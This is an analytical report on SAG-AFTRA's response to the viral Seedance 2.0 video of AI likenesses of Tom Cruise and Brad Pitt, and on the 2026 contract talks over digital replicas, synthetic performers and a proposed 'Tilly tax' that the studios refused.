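# SAG-AFTRA's response to the Seedance 2.0 Cruise–Pitt video and its AI contract demands

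## The video, the union's statement and the contract talks

SAG-AFTRA (the Screen Actors Guild–American Federation of Television and Radio Artists) is the American union for film and television actors. Its members, about 160,000 in all, also include broadcasters, dancers, recording artists, voice artists and stunt performers. On 9 February 2026 it opened talks with the major studios on a new version of its main agreement, the TV/Theatrical contract, which covers films, scripted television and streaming. Artificial intelligence was one of the main subjects. On 11 February an Irish director posted a 15-second video of AI likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting each other. He had made it with Seedance 2.0, a new video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. SAG-AFTRA publicly condemned the software on 13 February.

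The video and the contract talks fell in the same week, but they were separate matters. The union had approved its AI proposals before the video appeared, and in the dispute over the video it sided with the studios it was bargaining against.

### The studios' two associations

The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), founded in 1982, bargains with the unions on the studios' behalf. It negotiates for 300 production entities, according to its *Members, History, and Mission*. Producers that sign a union contract, called signatories, must follow it. The Motion Picture Association (MPA), by contrast, lobbies for the big studios and defends their copyrights.

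The Motion Picture Association and the AMPTP represent largely the same companies. The Motion Picture Association (2026) lists seven members: Netflix, Paramount, Amazon's film and streaming arms, Sony, Universal, Disney and Warner Bros. Discovery. During the previous round of talks, in 2023, SAG-AFTRA told its members that the AMPTP's leading companies were these same seven groups and Apple.

The studios and the actors had a common grievance against ByteDance. The studios own their films and characters, the actors have a claim to their own faces and voices, and ByteDance was letting people use all of these without permission or payment. In the contract talks, the studios were the likely users of AI, and the two sides were arguing over the terms of that use. The studios had objected in February to someone else making AI clips without a licence, not to AI clips as such. Disney had already struck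 an investment deal with OpenAI under which users' AI clips of its animated characters would appear on Disney+, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA, AMPTP Look for New Labor Contract In a Radically Changed Hollywood* noted a week before the talks.

### Replicas and synthetics

The dispute involves two kinds of AI figure, which the union's contract treats very differently. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, a members' guide to the 2023 contract, defines a digital replica as a digitally made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness. It defines a synthetic performer, or synthetic, as a figure that passes for a human being but resembles no recognisable performer and has no human voice behind it. The union's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024) explains that a figure voiced by a live actor is not a synthetic, and that a figure modelled on an actual performer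 is a replica.

The Cruise and Pitt who fight in the video are replicas, and the joke depends on viewers recognising the two men. The standard example of a synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actress" that the company Particle6 unveiled in 2025. Its creator, the Dutch actress and producer Eline Van der Velden, suggested at a summit in Zurich that a talent agency might sign it within months. SAG-AFTRA replied on 30 September 2025 that Tilly Norwood "is not an actor" and that its makers had used a program trained on professional performers' work without permission or payment. The union's statement appears in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*.

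The rules on replicas came out of the 2023 strike, which was mainly over streaming pay and AI. SAG-AFTRA members stopped work for 118 days, from 14 July until their negotiators reached a deal on 8 November. According to the SAG-AFTRA (2023) summary, the deal requires informed consent and payment for replicas of members, living or dead. A producer has to give the performer a reasonably specific description of what the replica will do, and the performer has to sign or initial the consent clause separately. Blanket permission for future projects does not count. If the replica appears in the production it was made for, the producer estimates in good faith how many days the performer would have worked in person and, with some exceptions, pays for those days. The performer also receives residuals, the further payments made when a production is reused or stays on a streaming service, as though they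 had been on set. For use in a different production, the two sides negotiate a fee no lower than the union's daily minimum.

Those rules would have applied to a clip like the February one only if a signatory had put it in a film. The clip would then have been an "independently created" replica, which a producer makes without the actor's participation and uses in a picture the actor did not work on. The producer would have had to ask both men and agree on a price with each, unless the First Amendment protected the use, as with satire or parody.

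The union won far less on synthetics in 2023. Producers promised to notify it before using one and to bargain over what they would give in return, but the contract set no price. The contract did require a producer who prompts a generator for one named actor's eyes and another's nose to get consent from both if the features are recognisable. The union told members in its April 2024 bulletin that it knew of no widespread plan to use synthetics.

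In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* (May 2026), Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's national executive director and chief negotiator, compared digital replicas with synthetic performers and saw "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". The main difference, he said, was that the person a replica copies has consent protections and is owed compensation. Nobody has that position with a synthetic, however many performers' work went into training the model, so a producer who would rather not ask or pay has a reason to prefer one. The best-known idea of the 2026 talks, a fee the trade calls the "Tilly tax", was meant to remove that reason by making a synthetic cost as much as a human actor. The fee would not have helped Cruise or Pitt, whose problem was that nobody had asked them.

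### The proposals before the clip

The TV/Theatrical contract ran until 30 June 2026, and SAG-AFTRA chose to start talks unusually early. Lowry (2026) reported in *Hollywood's Labor Pains* on 2 January that the talks would begin on 9 February and that the union was about to hold a last round of meetings with members about wages and working conditions. Later that month, at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, Crabtree-Ireland said the union would accept no deal without significant improvements, most prominently in AI protections and streaming pay. By the start of February, TheWrap expected the talks to focus on synthetics, along with a fee like the one in the union's contract for commercials. It also quoted an entertainment lawyer who expected the two sides to discuss payment for performers whose work trains AI models.

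On 7 February the union's national board voted unanimously for its package of proposals. In announcing the vote, the union said the proposals were confidential. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which is hostile to the union's leadership, quoted the announcement in an article attacking this secrecy. The public has no text of the proposals, so what outsiders know of the AI demands comes from interviews and reporters' sources. The clip cannot have caused the demands, because it appeared four days after the vote, and the chief negotiator had already talked about AI in public for weeks before the board voted.

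Talks opened on Monday 9 February. Sean Astin, the *Lord of the Rings* actor who had become the union's president the previous September, led its side with Crabtree-Ireland. Greg Hessinger, who led for the AMPTP, had once run the Screen Actors Guild. Davies reported that day, in *2 years after striking, SAG-AFTRA is reentering negotiations for a new contract*, that the two organisations had agreed to a media blackout for the duration of the talks.

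### A two-line prompt, perhaps

Ruairi Robinson, a science-fiction film-maker from Dublin, posted the clip on X on 11 February, according to the date on the post reproduced by Kotaku (2026). Kotaku's own text gives 10 February, probably because of time zones. The clip shows the two stars fighting on a ruined bridge. In the invented dialogue, the Pitt figure accuses the Cruise figure of killing the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and the Cruise figure replies that Epstein knew too much. Robinson later told The Times that he had made the clip "as a dumb joke" (*Why an Irish film-maker's AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified*, 2026). The clip spread quickly, helped by a despairing repost from Rhett Reese, a writer of the *Deadpool* films.

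Much of the alarm came from Robinson's claim in his post that the clip was the product of "a 2 line prompt". Aron Peterson, a software developer who has worked in film production and visual effects, did not believe it. He argued that video generators are bad at realistic camera movement, especially hand-held shake, and that the movement in this clip was convincing. He went to Seedance's website and, within ten seconds by his account, found green-screen footage of two stuntmen performing the same choreography. He inferred that a crew had filmed the stuntmen from several angles, and that someone had then generated a clip for each angle and joined the clips. Kotaku concluded that the software had probably replaced the faces and added a background to footage of a fight that people had performed.

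Peterson's find does not establish what Robinson typed or uploaded, but the matching choreography is hard to attribute to chance. Both accounts could be true, since Robinson may have entered a two-line prompt along with reference footage and pictures of faces, as Peterson suspected. The clip is therefore not reliable proof that two lines of text alone can produce a fight scene of this quality. The Times repeated the two-line version in March without addressing Peterson's objection.

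Whether Peterson is right matters more for jobs than for consent, since the faces belong to Cruise and Pitt either way. If he is right, the scene still needed two stunt performers, whose trade SAG-AFTRA represents. The software would have saved the cost of the stars, the set and much of the crew.

### What the union said

The studios responded first, through the Motion Picture Association (MPA). On Thursday 12 February its chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused ByteDance of "unauthorized use of U.S. copyrighted works on a massive scale" within a single day, and told it to stop at once. He mentioned copyright and American jobs, but not anyone's face or voice. An Associated Press report, *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates* (Ortutay, 2026), dates the statement to a Tuesday, which would be 10 February, but the MPA's website and other reports give 12 February.

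SAG-AFTRA followed on Friday 13 February, saying that it "stands with the studios in condemning the blatant infringement enabled by" the new model. Infringement is mainly a term of copyright law, and studios own most of the copyrights in Hollywood films. A performer's claim to a face or voice usually rests on the right of publicity, a right, mostly under state law, to control the commercial use of one's name, voice or likeness. The union treated both as infringement, adding that it includes "the unauthorized use of our members' voices and likenesses".

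The Cruise–Pitt clip fits the complaint about likenesses better than the one about copyright because it shows a new scene. The two men last appeared on screen together in 1994, in *Interview with the Vampire*, according to TechRadar's *'This is unacceptable'* (2026). Other Seedance clips from that week gave the studios a clearer copyright case because they showed characters from existing films.

The union also said that this "undercuts the ability of human talent to earn a livelihood". This was its least supported claim, because Seedance 2.0 was days old, the best-known clip was a joke that nobody had paid for, and the union cited no lost role. The claim may well prove correct as a forecast. It was also the only point in the statement that addressed the subject of the contract talks, where the question was whether producers would use AI figures in place of actors they would otherwise hire.

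Finally, the union accused ByteDance of disregarding "law, ethics, industry standards and basic principles of consent", and said that responsibility was "nonexistent here". The accusation about consent was well supported. No report suggests that anyone asked Cruise or Pitt, and a requirement to ask first is the core of what SAG-AFTRA won in 2023. But the "industry standards" are largely terms that the union negotiated with its own signatories, and ByteDance had never agreed to them.

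The union's statement called the situation unacceptable but made no demand, whereas Rivkin had told ByteDance to stop. It did not mention the AMPTP, the contract or a fee on synthetics. The blackout is one likely reason, and it would have been awkward anyway to declare solidarity with the studios and ask them for a fee in the same paragraph. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes SAG-AFTRA, did call for action that day, urging the authorities to use every legal tool against what it called theft.

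The statement came from a spokesperson, not Astin, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*. But Astin had a personal stake in the matter. Screen Daily reported that one of the Seedance clips circulating at the time was a *Lord of the Rings* spoof with AI versions of him and Elijah Wood in their old roles. He had already told TechRadar in January that increasingly realistic tools in the hands of the public could "pose an existential threat to our organization".

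### From the blackout to the June vote

The negotiators had planned at least four weeks of talks. They continued into the week of 9 March and stopped on 15 March so that the studios could begin talks with the writers' union. They met again on 27 April and reached a tentative agreement on 2 May. AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026) gives these dates. The board approved the deal, which lasts four years instead of the previous three and leaves out the fee on synthetics. Ballots went out on 14 May and voting closed on 4 June, according to Bleeding Cool's *SAG-AFTRA National Board "Decisively" Approves Tentative Agreement* (2026). The members ratified the contract by a wide margin.

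It is hard to say whether the clip influenced the negotiators. Bargaining continued for more than a month afterward, long enough for the clip to matter, and either side could have used it. The union could have pointed to how good the technology had become, and the studios to a foreign rival that paid no actors. The blackout kept any such exchange from the public. When TheWrap explained in May how the two sides had settled the question of synthetic performers, it used Tilly Norwood as its example and did not mention Seedance.

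## The union's case for making AI performers as costly as human ones

The consent rules that SAG-AFTRA won in 2023 do not help an actor who loses a part to a synthetic performer, because that actor has nothing to sign and may never learn that the job existed. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland called the tools that make synthetic performers the greatest danger to jobs in *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*, an America's Work Force Union Podcast interview given after members ratified the 2026 contract. He said a synthetic performer requires no human performer, not even one to copy.

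Crabtree-Ireland argued for the idea behind the fee at the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2026. He said that if a synthetic performer costs as much as a person, producers are "going to choose a human every time", according to The A.V. Club, which cited The Hollywood Reporter.

A producer who uses a synthetic performer instead of an actor saves the actor's wage, the residuals and the contributions to the union's health and pension plans. A big enough saving can make up for any bad acting. A fee equal to the saving would leave the producer to choose on quality, and the union is confident that producers would then choose human actors.

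Pay is only part of what an actor costs, though. Actors also travel, need rest and have other commitments. Synthetics cost money to make, too. A fee equal to an actor's pay would therefore bring the two costs closer without necessarily making them equal. Some producers also want synthetics for reasons other than saving money. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap in May that producers talk about shots too dangerous or physically impossible for any human, including stunt performers. A fee would do little to deter those uses, but many of them would not have employed a human anyway.

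On 26 March, while talks with the studios were paused, he returned to the subject at a workers' summit in Washington held by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans," he said, according to *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026). He also called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way for the regulation of AI technology".

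He had a good case that bargaining was faster. The actors' negotiated consent rules dated from 2023, while at the same event he was still asking Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, which would give people ownership of their own voice and likeness. His claim that bargaining was "most effective" is weaker, because a contract binds only the companies that sign it. But the bill would protect real people from unauthorised copies, and a synthetic performer has no real person behind it, so only bargaining could address synthetics.

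### Tilly Norwood

Tilly Norwood first appeared in July 2025 in a comedy sketch called *AI Commissioner*, according to Fox Business' *SAG-AFTRA condemns AI 'synthetic performers' after artificial actress goes viral*. Xicoia, the AI division of Particle6, made the sketch. It had 16 AI-generated characters and starred Norwood, a brown-haired young woman with a British accent and her own social media profile.

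The dispute with the union began two months later, when Eline Van der Velden spoke in Zurich about a possible agency signing. Comics Beat's *SAG-AFTRA firmly states AI can’t replace human performers* (2025) dates her remarks to 27 September. Agents find work for their clients, so a signing would have put the character up for parts alongside human actors. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Hollywood performers union condemns AI-generated ‘actress’ Tilly Norwood* (2025) reports that this prospect prompted the union's condemnation three days later.

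The union said that Norwood was not an actor, that the character had no life experience or emotion, and that audiences were not interested in such material. Pixelated Geek's *SAG-AFTRA releases statement on Synthetic Performer* (2025) reproduces this part of the statement. The union also accused the character's makers of using "stolen performances to put actors out of work", and reminded producers that they could not use a synthetic performer without notifying the union and bargaining with it.

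Two of these claims are in tension, because if audiences have no interest in synthetics, producers will lose money on them and actors have little to fear. Many viewers do seem reluctant, but not all. EMARKETER's *SAG-AFTRA’s proposed ‘Tilly tax’ may erase AI talent’s cost advantage* cites figures from the research firm Luminate in which 48% of American film and television viewers were uncomfortable with entirely synthetic actors and 22% were comfortable. A producer might reasonably expect to win over some of the nearly one-third who were neither.

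Bloomberg Law's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025) reported that Van der Velden replied by comparing AI to a new paintbrush and saying the character "represents experimentation, not substitution". Her plan to find it an agent is hard to reconcile with that claim. The claim is more plausible if she meant that Norwood had not yet replaced anyone. Michigan Public (2025) noted that the character had only delivered monologues to the camera, and that it was unclear whether it could play a scene with other actors. In February 2026, some AI experts were still telling TheWrap that the concern was overblown and that a synthetic performer could not yet carry a Hollywood film, but the union did not want to wait until one could.

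Crabtree-Ireland made a different argument in January 2026 in the World Economic Forum essay *Why labelling AI an ‘actor’ creates real-world risks* (2026), which ITWeb attributes to him. He argued that an actor signs contracts and answers for what they do, and that a synthetic performer can do neither. If a synthetic newsreader defames someone, the people who built and deployed it are responsible, and giving it a human job title helps hide their responsibility. He wanted producers to speak of licensing software and to name the humans responsible for it, but he did not ask anyone to stop using it.

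The fee got its nickname from the Tilly Norwood affair, but SAG-AFTRA had already put a price on synthetic performers in its commercials contract, dated 8 May 2025, two months before the character's debut.

### The price in a commercial

The union negotiated that contract with the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and advertising agencies. It runs until 31 March 2028. An actor in a commercial earns a session fee for making it, use fees when it runs, and holding fees that keep it available to the advertiser between runs. The AI terms build on these payments. For a principal role at scale, the minimum the union sets for a type of work, the SAG-AFTRA (2025) memorandum of agreement requires the following:

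| Who or what plays the role | Minimum payment | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| An actor in person | 1 session fee, plus use and holding fees | The actor |
| A digital replica of an actor | 1.5 session fees, plus use and holding fees | The actor |
| A synthetic, with at least one human principal on camera | 1.5 session fees, plus use and holding fees | The union's health and retirement plans |
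| A synthetic, in a commercial with only synthetics | Whatever the advertiser and the union negotiate | The union's health and retirement plans |
| A synthetic prompted with an actor's name, picture or recording | 1 session fee | That actor |

For a replica, consent comes before payment. The advertiser has to describe the intended use and get the actor's agreement, 48 hours ahead if reasonably possible. In the memorandum's example, an actor agrees that her replica may float through a house to show how light a yogurt is. The advertiser may later put the replica on a magic carpet, because that is also floating, but it must ask again if it wants the replica to meditate on a mountain.

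The actor then gets half a session fee more than for a day in person, although one full session fee can count towards the use fees. Any time the actor spends making the replica at the advertiser's request counts as work. If the actor's pay already covers the performance that the replica replaces, the advertiser owes no extra session payment. Consent to new performances lapses during a strike over the contract, so advertisers cannot use replicas to get around the strike.

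The contract bars advertisers from using synthetics "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". An advertiser that does so owes the benefit plans what a human would have earned in the role. That rule alone would be hard to enforce, since the union would have to show the advertiser's motive. But the union reads the contract as also requiring a fixed payment of 1.5 session fees whenever a synthetic appears alongside a human, regardless of motive. Its summary of the contract (SAG-AFTRA, 2025) lists the payment separately, though the memorandum's wording leaves some room to treat it as a penalty for breaking the rule on motive.

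On that reading, a synthetic performer costs more than a person. Advertisers that authorise the committee to bargain for them add 19.95% to an actor's pay for the benefit plans and related funds. Adding the same percentage to 1.5 session fees gives a total of about 1.8 session fees, compared with about 1.2 for an actor working in person at scale. Use and holding fees are extra in both cases.

The contract is weaker where an advertiser employs nobody. A commercial with only synthetics has no set price, and the memorandum speaks of negotiating the amount, "if any". The union's summary leaves those two words out. Prompting offers another cheap route. An advertiser who types in an actor's name to generate a synthetic needs that actor's consent, but the minimum is one session fee, with no further payment under the AI terms. A well-known actor can refuse or ask for far more. An unknown one may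 take the minimum, and the advertiser then gets a synthetic for less than a replica of the same person would cost. (If viewers could recognise the actor in the result, it would not count as a synthetic.)

Before the studio talks, TheWrap described the model as a payment equal to an actor's wage for any synthetic performer used in a job that a union actor could have done. That is a fair account of what the union wanted, but the terms it got from the advertisers were less generous.

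### Songs and video games

SAG-AFTRA also represents singers, and its contract with the record labels applies the same idea to royalties. A label must pay streaming royalties on a track with a synthetic voice, just as it would on a track with a human one. These royalties rise with the song's success, so a label cannot avoid them by producing a hit cheaply.

The 2025 video game agreement followed a strike over AI that began in July 2024 and lasted almost eleven months. It is a precedent for consent and pay when a company copies a performer, more than for a charge on synthetic performers. Game companies must disclose their use of a performer's replica and get consent for it, and the agreement sets pay for that use. As in commercials, performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Voice actors have particular reason to want this, because a game company with a good copy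 of a character's voice could otherwise keep generating lines while the actor was on strike.

### What the fee for films and television would have looked like

TheWrap published the fullest description of the fee in May, reporting that any production using a synthetic performer would pay what it would have paid a SAG-AFTRA member for the role. That amount is unclear because members range from day players earning scale, the union minimum, to film stars earning far more. The commercials contract bases its fixed payment on scale, which protects actors who work for the minimum better than those who earn more. No report states whether the union wanted the same approach with the studios, or whether the fee would have applied to a synthetic performer in the background of a crowd scene.

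Reports also differ on where the money would go. In January, Variety described a royalty paid into a union fund as one of the ideas "kicking around", in a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Unable To Stop AI, SAG-AFTRA Mulls a Studio Tax On Digital Performers* (2026). In February, TheWrap suggested the money could go to the union's health plan or to a shared pool like the "Robin Hood" fund for streaming, which collects a quarter of the bonus that a streaming hit earns and shares it among film and television performers generally.

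Where the fee goes matters to an actor who loses a part. Members have to earn a minimum amount to qualify for the health plan, and in 2020 the plan stopped counting residuals towards it. An actor whose roles went to synthetic performers could fall below the minimum and lose coverage under the plan that the fee was supporting. A shared pool might reach such an actor, depending on how the union divided it, but neither arrangement would replace the lost wage.

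Reports also disagree over whether the fee would have applied to replicas. EMARKETER, citing Bloomberg, reported that it would cover both replicas and synthetics. But Swezey's Bloomberg article reports that the union wanted to limit both kinds of AI performer, then describes the fee as a charge on synthetics. EMARKETER seems to have combined the two statements. TheWrap also ties the fee to synthetics, which fits the proposal's logic because the 2023 contract already required producers to pay actors for using their replicas. The published reporting supports a fee on synthetics alone, but nobody outside the talks can rule out a wider version without the text of the proposals.

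### Whether the union tabled it

Crabtree-Ireland publicly argued for the principle before the talks and again during the March break. In his reported remarks, he did not say either time that the union had proposed a specific fee to the studios, and the media blackout gave him good reason not to.

Some press reports were more certain that the union had sought the fee than their evidence justified. The headline on Swezey's article said the union was bargaining for it, but the text quotes no proposal and no one who had seen one. EMARKETER stated as fact that SAG-AFTRA had proposed it. ArcaMax, writing in March when the talks were already a month old, said only that the union was "expected to propose" it. In May, after the deal, TheWrap likewise wrote only that people had expected such a proposal going into the talks.

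None of these reports shows that the union formally proposed the fee. The best hint that it came up in bargaining is that two studio sources told TheWrap the idea was a nonstarter, which suggests the studios had considered it. But they could have read about it in the trade press in January and rejected it then.

It may yet do so. Crabtree-Ireland, now the union's CEO, is due to lead it through 2032 (Fuster, 2026, *Duncan Crabtree-Ireland Promoted to SAG-AFTRA CEO With 4-Year Contract Extension*), so he should still be in charge when the 2026 contract comes up for renewal.

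### A price instead of a ban

Crabtree-Ireland gave two reasons against a complete ban on synthetics, even though the union had said in 2025 that it opposed replacing human performers with them. In the interview with America's Work Force Union Podcast, he said that the union could not enforce a ban against AI companies outside its contracts, and that the studios had a legitimate fear of losing out to those companies. He was defending the ratified contract, which replaced the fee with a duty to notify and bargain, but his reasoning also applies to a fee.

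A fee, like a ban, would not bind companies outside the contract, so a studio that paid it would still have higher costs than a rival that had signed nothing. But if a competitor had a success with synthetic actors, the studio could pay the fee and use them too, whereas under a ban it would have to break its contract to do so. That makes a fee easier for a studio to accept, and the union can enforce only the terms that studios sign.

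A fee would also raise money when it failed to deter the use of synthetic performers. The benefit plans are funded largely by employer contributions based on actors' pay, and a role played by a synthetic performer generates none. In commercials, the payment goes to those plans, so members get some benefit even when an advertiser uses a synthetic performer.

For the union, though, the main attraction of a fee is that it targets the financial reason for replacing actors without restricting the technology. The union does not have to prove that synthetic performers act badly or decide which stories may use them. A director who needs one for a story could still use it, but a producer could no longer save an actor's wage by doing so.

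## The studios' case for keeping AI options open

The studios and the union bargained under a media blackout, so the best account of why the studios refused the fee comes from two anonymous studio sources. They told TheWrap in May that the fee was a nonstarter for the AMPTP because it would have put a price on using synthetic performers, which the studios were not doing and still considered hypothetical.

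One reply is that a studio with no plans to use synthetic performers could have agreed to the fee and never paid it. Carly Turro, an actress who had appeared in *Homeland*, made a similar point on a picket line in July 2023. She told Reuters that if the studios were not planning to replace actors with AI, putting that in the contract would be "a no-brainer" (Chmielewski, 2023).

The studios' refusal to accept a fee they did not expect to pay soon makes more sense if they thought they might want synthetics later. Negotiators usually start from the existing contract, so employers who accept a fee while it costs them nothing may have to make concessions to remove it once it costs a lot. The studios also had reason to worry about precedent, because the union's contracts with different industries often influence one another, as TheWrap noted before the talks. The idea of the fee had come from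 the commercials contract. The studios have not spelled out this reasoning in their reported comments.

### Pricing a technology early

A related argument is that rules written before anyone uses a technology may fit it badly. A fee equal to an actor's pay assumes that a synthetic performer replaces a countable number of actors for a countable number of days. That assumption works for a synthetic shopkeeper with two scenes, but less well for thousands of generated spectators in a stadium, many of whom no producer would have hired extras to play.

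The published reports only imply this argument. Ivy Kagen Bierman, who chairs the entertainment practice at the law firm Loeb & Loeb, came closest to stating it. She told TheWrap that the duty to notify and bargain, which the two sides agreed to instead of a fee, allowed discussion "in real time on real projects" and could lead to more concrete rules in the next contract if the industry needed them.

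The recent history of digital replicas gives the argument some support. In 2023, according to Chmielewski, the studios wanted to keep using 3D body scans to capture actors' likenesses. By February 2026, Ruairi Robinson could make a convincing video of Tom Cruise without scanning him, so a rule that covered only scans would have been out of date in less than three years.

But the 2023 contract's rule on replicas made without the actor's participation still works well, because it depends on whose face or voice appears, not on how the producer made the copy. A fee on any synthetic performer that takes a human role could work the same way. The worry that a fee would fit badly is therefore a better argument against setting a particular amount in 2026 than against ever having a fee.

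The studios could also argue that competitors outside the contract would not pay the fee. No studio source in the published accounts links these competitors to the fee, and the clearest support for the argument is Duncan Crabtree-Ireland's admission that the studios had reason to fear them.

The studios face competition from outside Hollywood. *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Bob Lang, founder of Explosive Options, as saying that Netflix was competing with TikTok, YouTube Shorts and "everything people do on their phones". *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026) also names YouTube and TikTok as rivals for viewers' attention.

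However, neither article attributes this competition to synthetic actors, and the fee would not have raised the cost of a film with a human cast. The argument would be stronger if unsigned companies began to attract large audiences with cheap synthetic casts.

### The 2023 precedent

The studios gave much the same answer in 2023. TheWrap reported that they have always been reluctant to write contract terms for technology without an established record of use, and that this reluctance led to that year's deadlock over AI.

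The studio sources who spoke to Reuters that July were franker than those of 2026. They said nobody had yet created a synthetic performer from a blend of actors' images, but the studios wanted to reserve the right to do so. The union wanted companies to consult it and get its approval before casting a synthetic performer in place of an actor. The studios, which Chmielewski described as "eager to preserve creative options", offered notice and a chance to negotiate. The 2023 contract ended up close to that offer.

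In both rounds of bargaining, the studios preferred to discuss each case as it arose. They resisted a union veto over synthetic performers in 2023 and a price for using them in 2026. They conceded more in the second round, and the new contract lets the union take a dispute over a synthetic performer to arbitration and seek damages.

Events between the two rounds gave the studios some grounds for saying the matter could wait. Crabtree-Ireland said, in a talk quoted on a SAG-AFTRA podcast page, that the 2023 negotiations had shown an industry more interested in replicas than in "full synthesis to replace performances". He thought the union's main task during that contract was to secure consent and pay for replicas. In its April 2024 bulletin, the union also reported no widespread plan to use synthetics.

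The technology improved a great deal in the meantime, though. Studios can keep making this argument until producers start using synthetic performers, and by then some actors may already have lost work. It would also be harder for the union to ask studios to give up the savings once they had begun to count on them.

### What the studios were using AI for

Studios were already using generative AI, although the two studio sources described synthetic performers as hypothetical. Netflix has been the most open about its use. In July 2025 its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, said that the Argentine science-fiction series *El Eternauta* contained the first finished generative AI footage in a Netflix original. He said that AI tools had produced the sequence, in which a building collapses in Buenos Aires, ten times faster than traditional visual effects could have, and that the show could not have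 afforded it otherwise. According to TVBEurope, he called AI a way to make films and series "better, not just cheaper", but Engadget's *Netflix is already using generative AI in its original shows* called the series a prototype for avoiding costs that Netflix did not want to bear.

A year later, Netflix's *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), dated 16 July, told investors that the company's creative partners had used generative AI in roughly 300 titles that year, most heavily in post-production. It said the tools increasingly gave better results faster and at lower cost, and that some productions would have had to leave out key shots without them. The letter named *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and the American documentary series *The American Experiment*, and listed enhanced crowds, historical battles and wide establishing shots as examples of the work.

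*The American Experiment* contained 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, which Sarandos said the production had made "twice as fast and at half the cost". Gerut reported that he expected Netflix to put such savings into more programmes. The company planned to spend up to $20 billion on content in 2026, compared with $17.1 billion in 2025. In March, during the AMPTP's talks with the actors, it also bought InterPositive, Ben Affleck's film technology company, reportedly for up to $600 million.

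Disney was more hesitant. For its live-action *Moana*, the studio explored putting an AI version of Dwayne Johnson's face on the body of his cousin, Tanoai Reed, in certain shots. Cartoon Brew, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, wrote that the idea took 18 months of negotiations and technical preparation, but the footage never reached the final cut. The result would have been a digital replica, and Johnson, as a star, had the power to bargain over it.

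Disney came closer to an AI performer with *Tron: Ares*, a 2025 film about an AI soldier who enters the real world. According to To Vima, executives proposed using AI for an animated sidekick called Bit, partly as a marketing idea, but Disney dropped the plan largely for fear of bad publicity. Bit would not have met the union's definition of a synthetic, because an animated sidekick does not pass for a human. Still, the episode shows that a major studio had considered giving a character to AI before it told the union's negotiators, or at least the press, that synthetic actors were hypothetical. It also shows that public hostility can deter a studio without any fee.

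None of these projects put a synthetic in a speaking role, so the studio sources' claim to TheWrap that synthetics were hypothetical is well supported for leading and supporting roles. It is uncertain for background roles. If an "enhanced" crowd contains generated people whom nobody could recognise, they seem to fit the union's definition of synthetics, and some may have replaced extras. Netflix's letter does not describe how the productions made their crowds or how many extras they hired. Two of the three titles it named are foreign productions, which SAG-AFTRA's contract would not normally cover.

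Executives talked mostly about saving money on effects, but the line between effects and acting is not always clear. In 2023 a studio source told Chmielewski that digitally changing a word or two of dialogue, or altering a costume, could save hundreds of thousands of dollars in reshooting a scene. A reshoot also gives actors another day's paid work, so a studio that avoids one can spend less on actors without casting a synthetic performer. A fee on synthetic performers would not reduce that saving.

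### Condemning Seedance and refusing the fee

Three months after the studios condemned ByteDance's software, studio sources explained why the studios would not pay a fee on their own AI performers. Actors might reasonably see a double standard. Cartoon Brew had already noted in 2025 that Disney was testing AI while hiring lawyers to protect its characters from the same technology.

The studios see the two positions as consistent. A studio wants to decide who may use its characters and at what price, and ByteDance threatened that control. It also wants to decide whether to make its next film with actors, animation, effects or AI, and the fee would have limited that choice.

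This gives them a real interest in common with the actors, but a limited one. Three cases show where it stops:

| Use of AI | The studio's interest | The actor's interest |
|---|---|---|
| An outside company's software copies a scene from a studio film, with the actor's face in it | Opposes it, because it owns the film | Opposes it, because nobody asked or paid |
| An outside company's software puts the actor in a new scene | Has a weaker copyright claim unless the scene uses its characters | Has the same complaint as before |
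| A studio uses lawfully obtained software to cast a synthetic in an original film | May save money | May lose a part |

In the first case, the two sides can fight together, and they have a further reason to do so because studios lose sales and actors lose residuals if free copies draw audiences away from the originals. The Cruise–Pitt clip is closer to the second case. The fee concerns the third case, where the studio itself uses the AI and no outsider has taken anything from it.

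Licensing films to AI companies would divide studios and actors further. A studio that was paid for the use of its films would have what it wanted, but the actors in them would still want to know whether their consent was required and whether they would share the money.

### A fourth year without a strike

RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) reported that the AMPTP's top priority with every union was a longer period without strikes. Keeping the fee out of the contract was therefore not the studios' main goal in 2026. The trade press reported in January that the studios wanted five-year contracts instead of the usual three-year ones.

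Two studio-side sources told TheWrap that the studios were under pressure to make streaming profitable, had promised cinemas more films, and wanted no further risk of a strike that decade. One executive said that many projects approved before the 2023 strikes "just never got off the ground" afterwards, because actors were no longer available or productions had lost their locations. Actors had suffered too. Los Angeles County had 46.5% fewer shooting days in 2025 than in 2022, according to FilmLA, and many performers had used up their savings during the strikes.

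The studios planned to offer the unions record contributions to their health plans in return for longer contracts. That offer suited the writers, whose four-year deal brought their health plan $321 million. It was less tempting to SAG-AFTRA, because its health plan was in better financial shape than other unions' plans. A studio insider acknowledged this to TheWrap before the talks.

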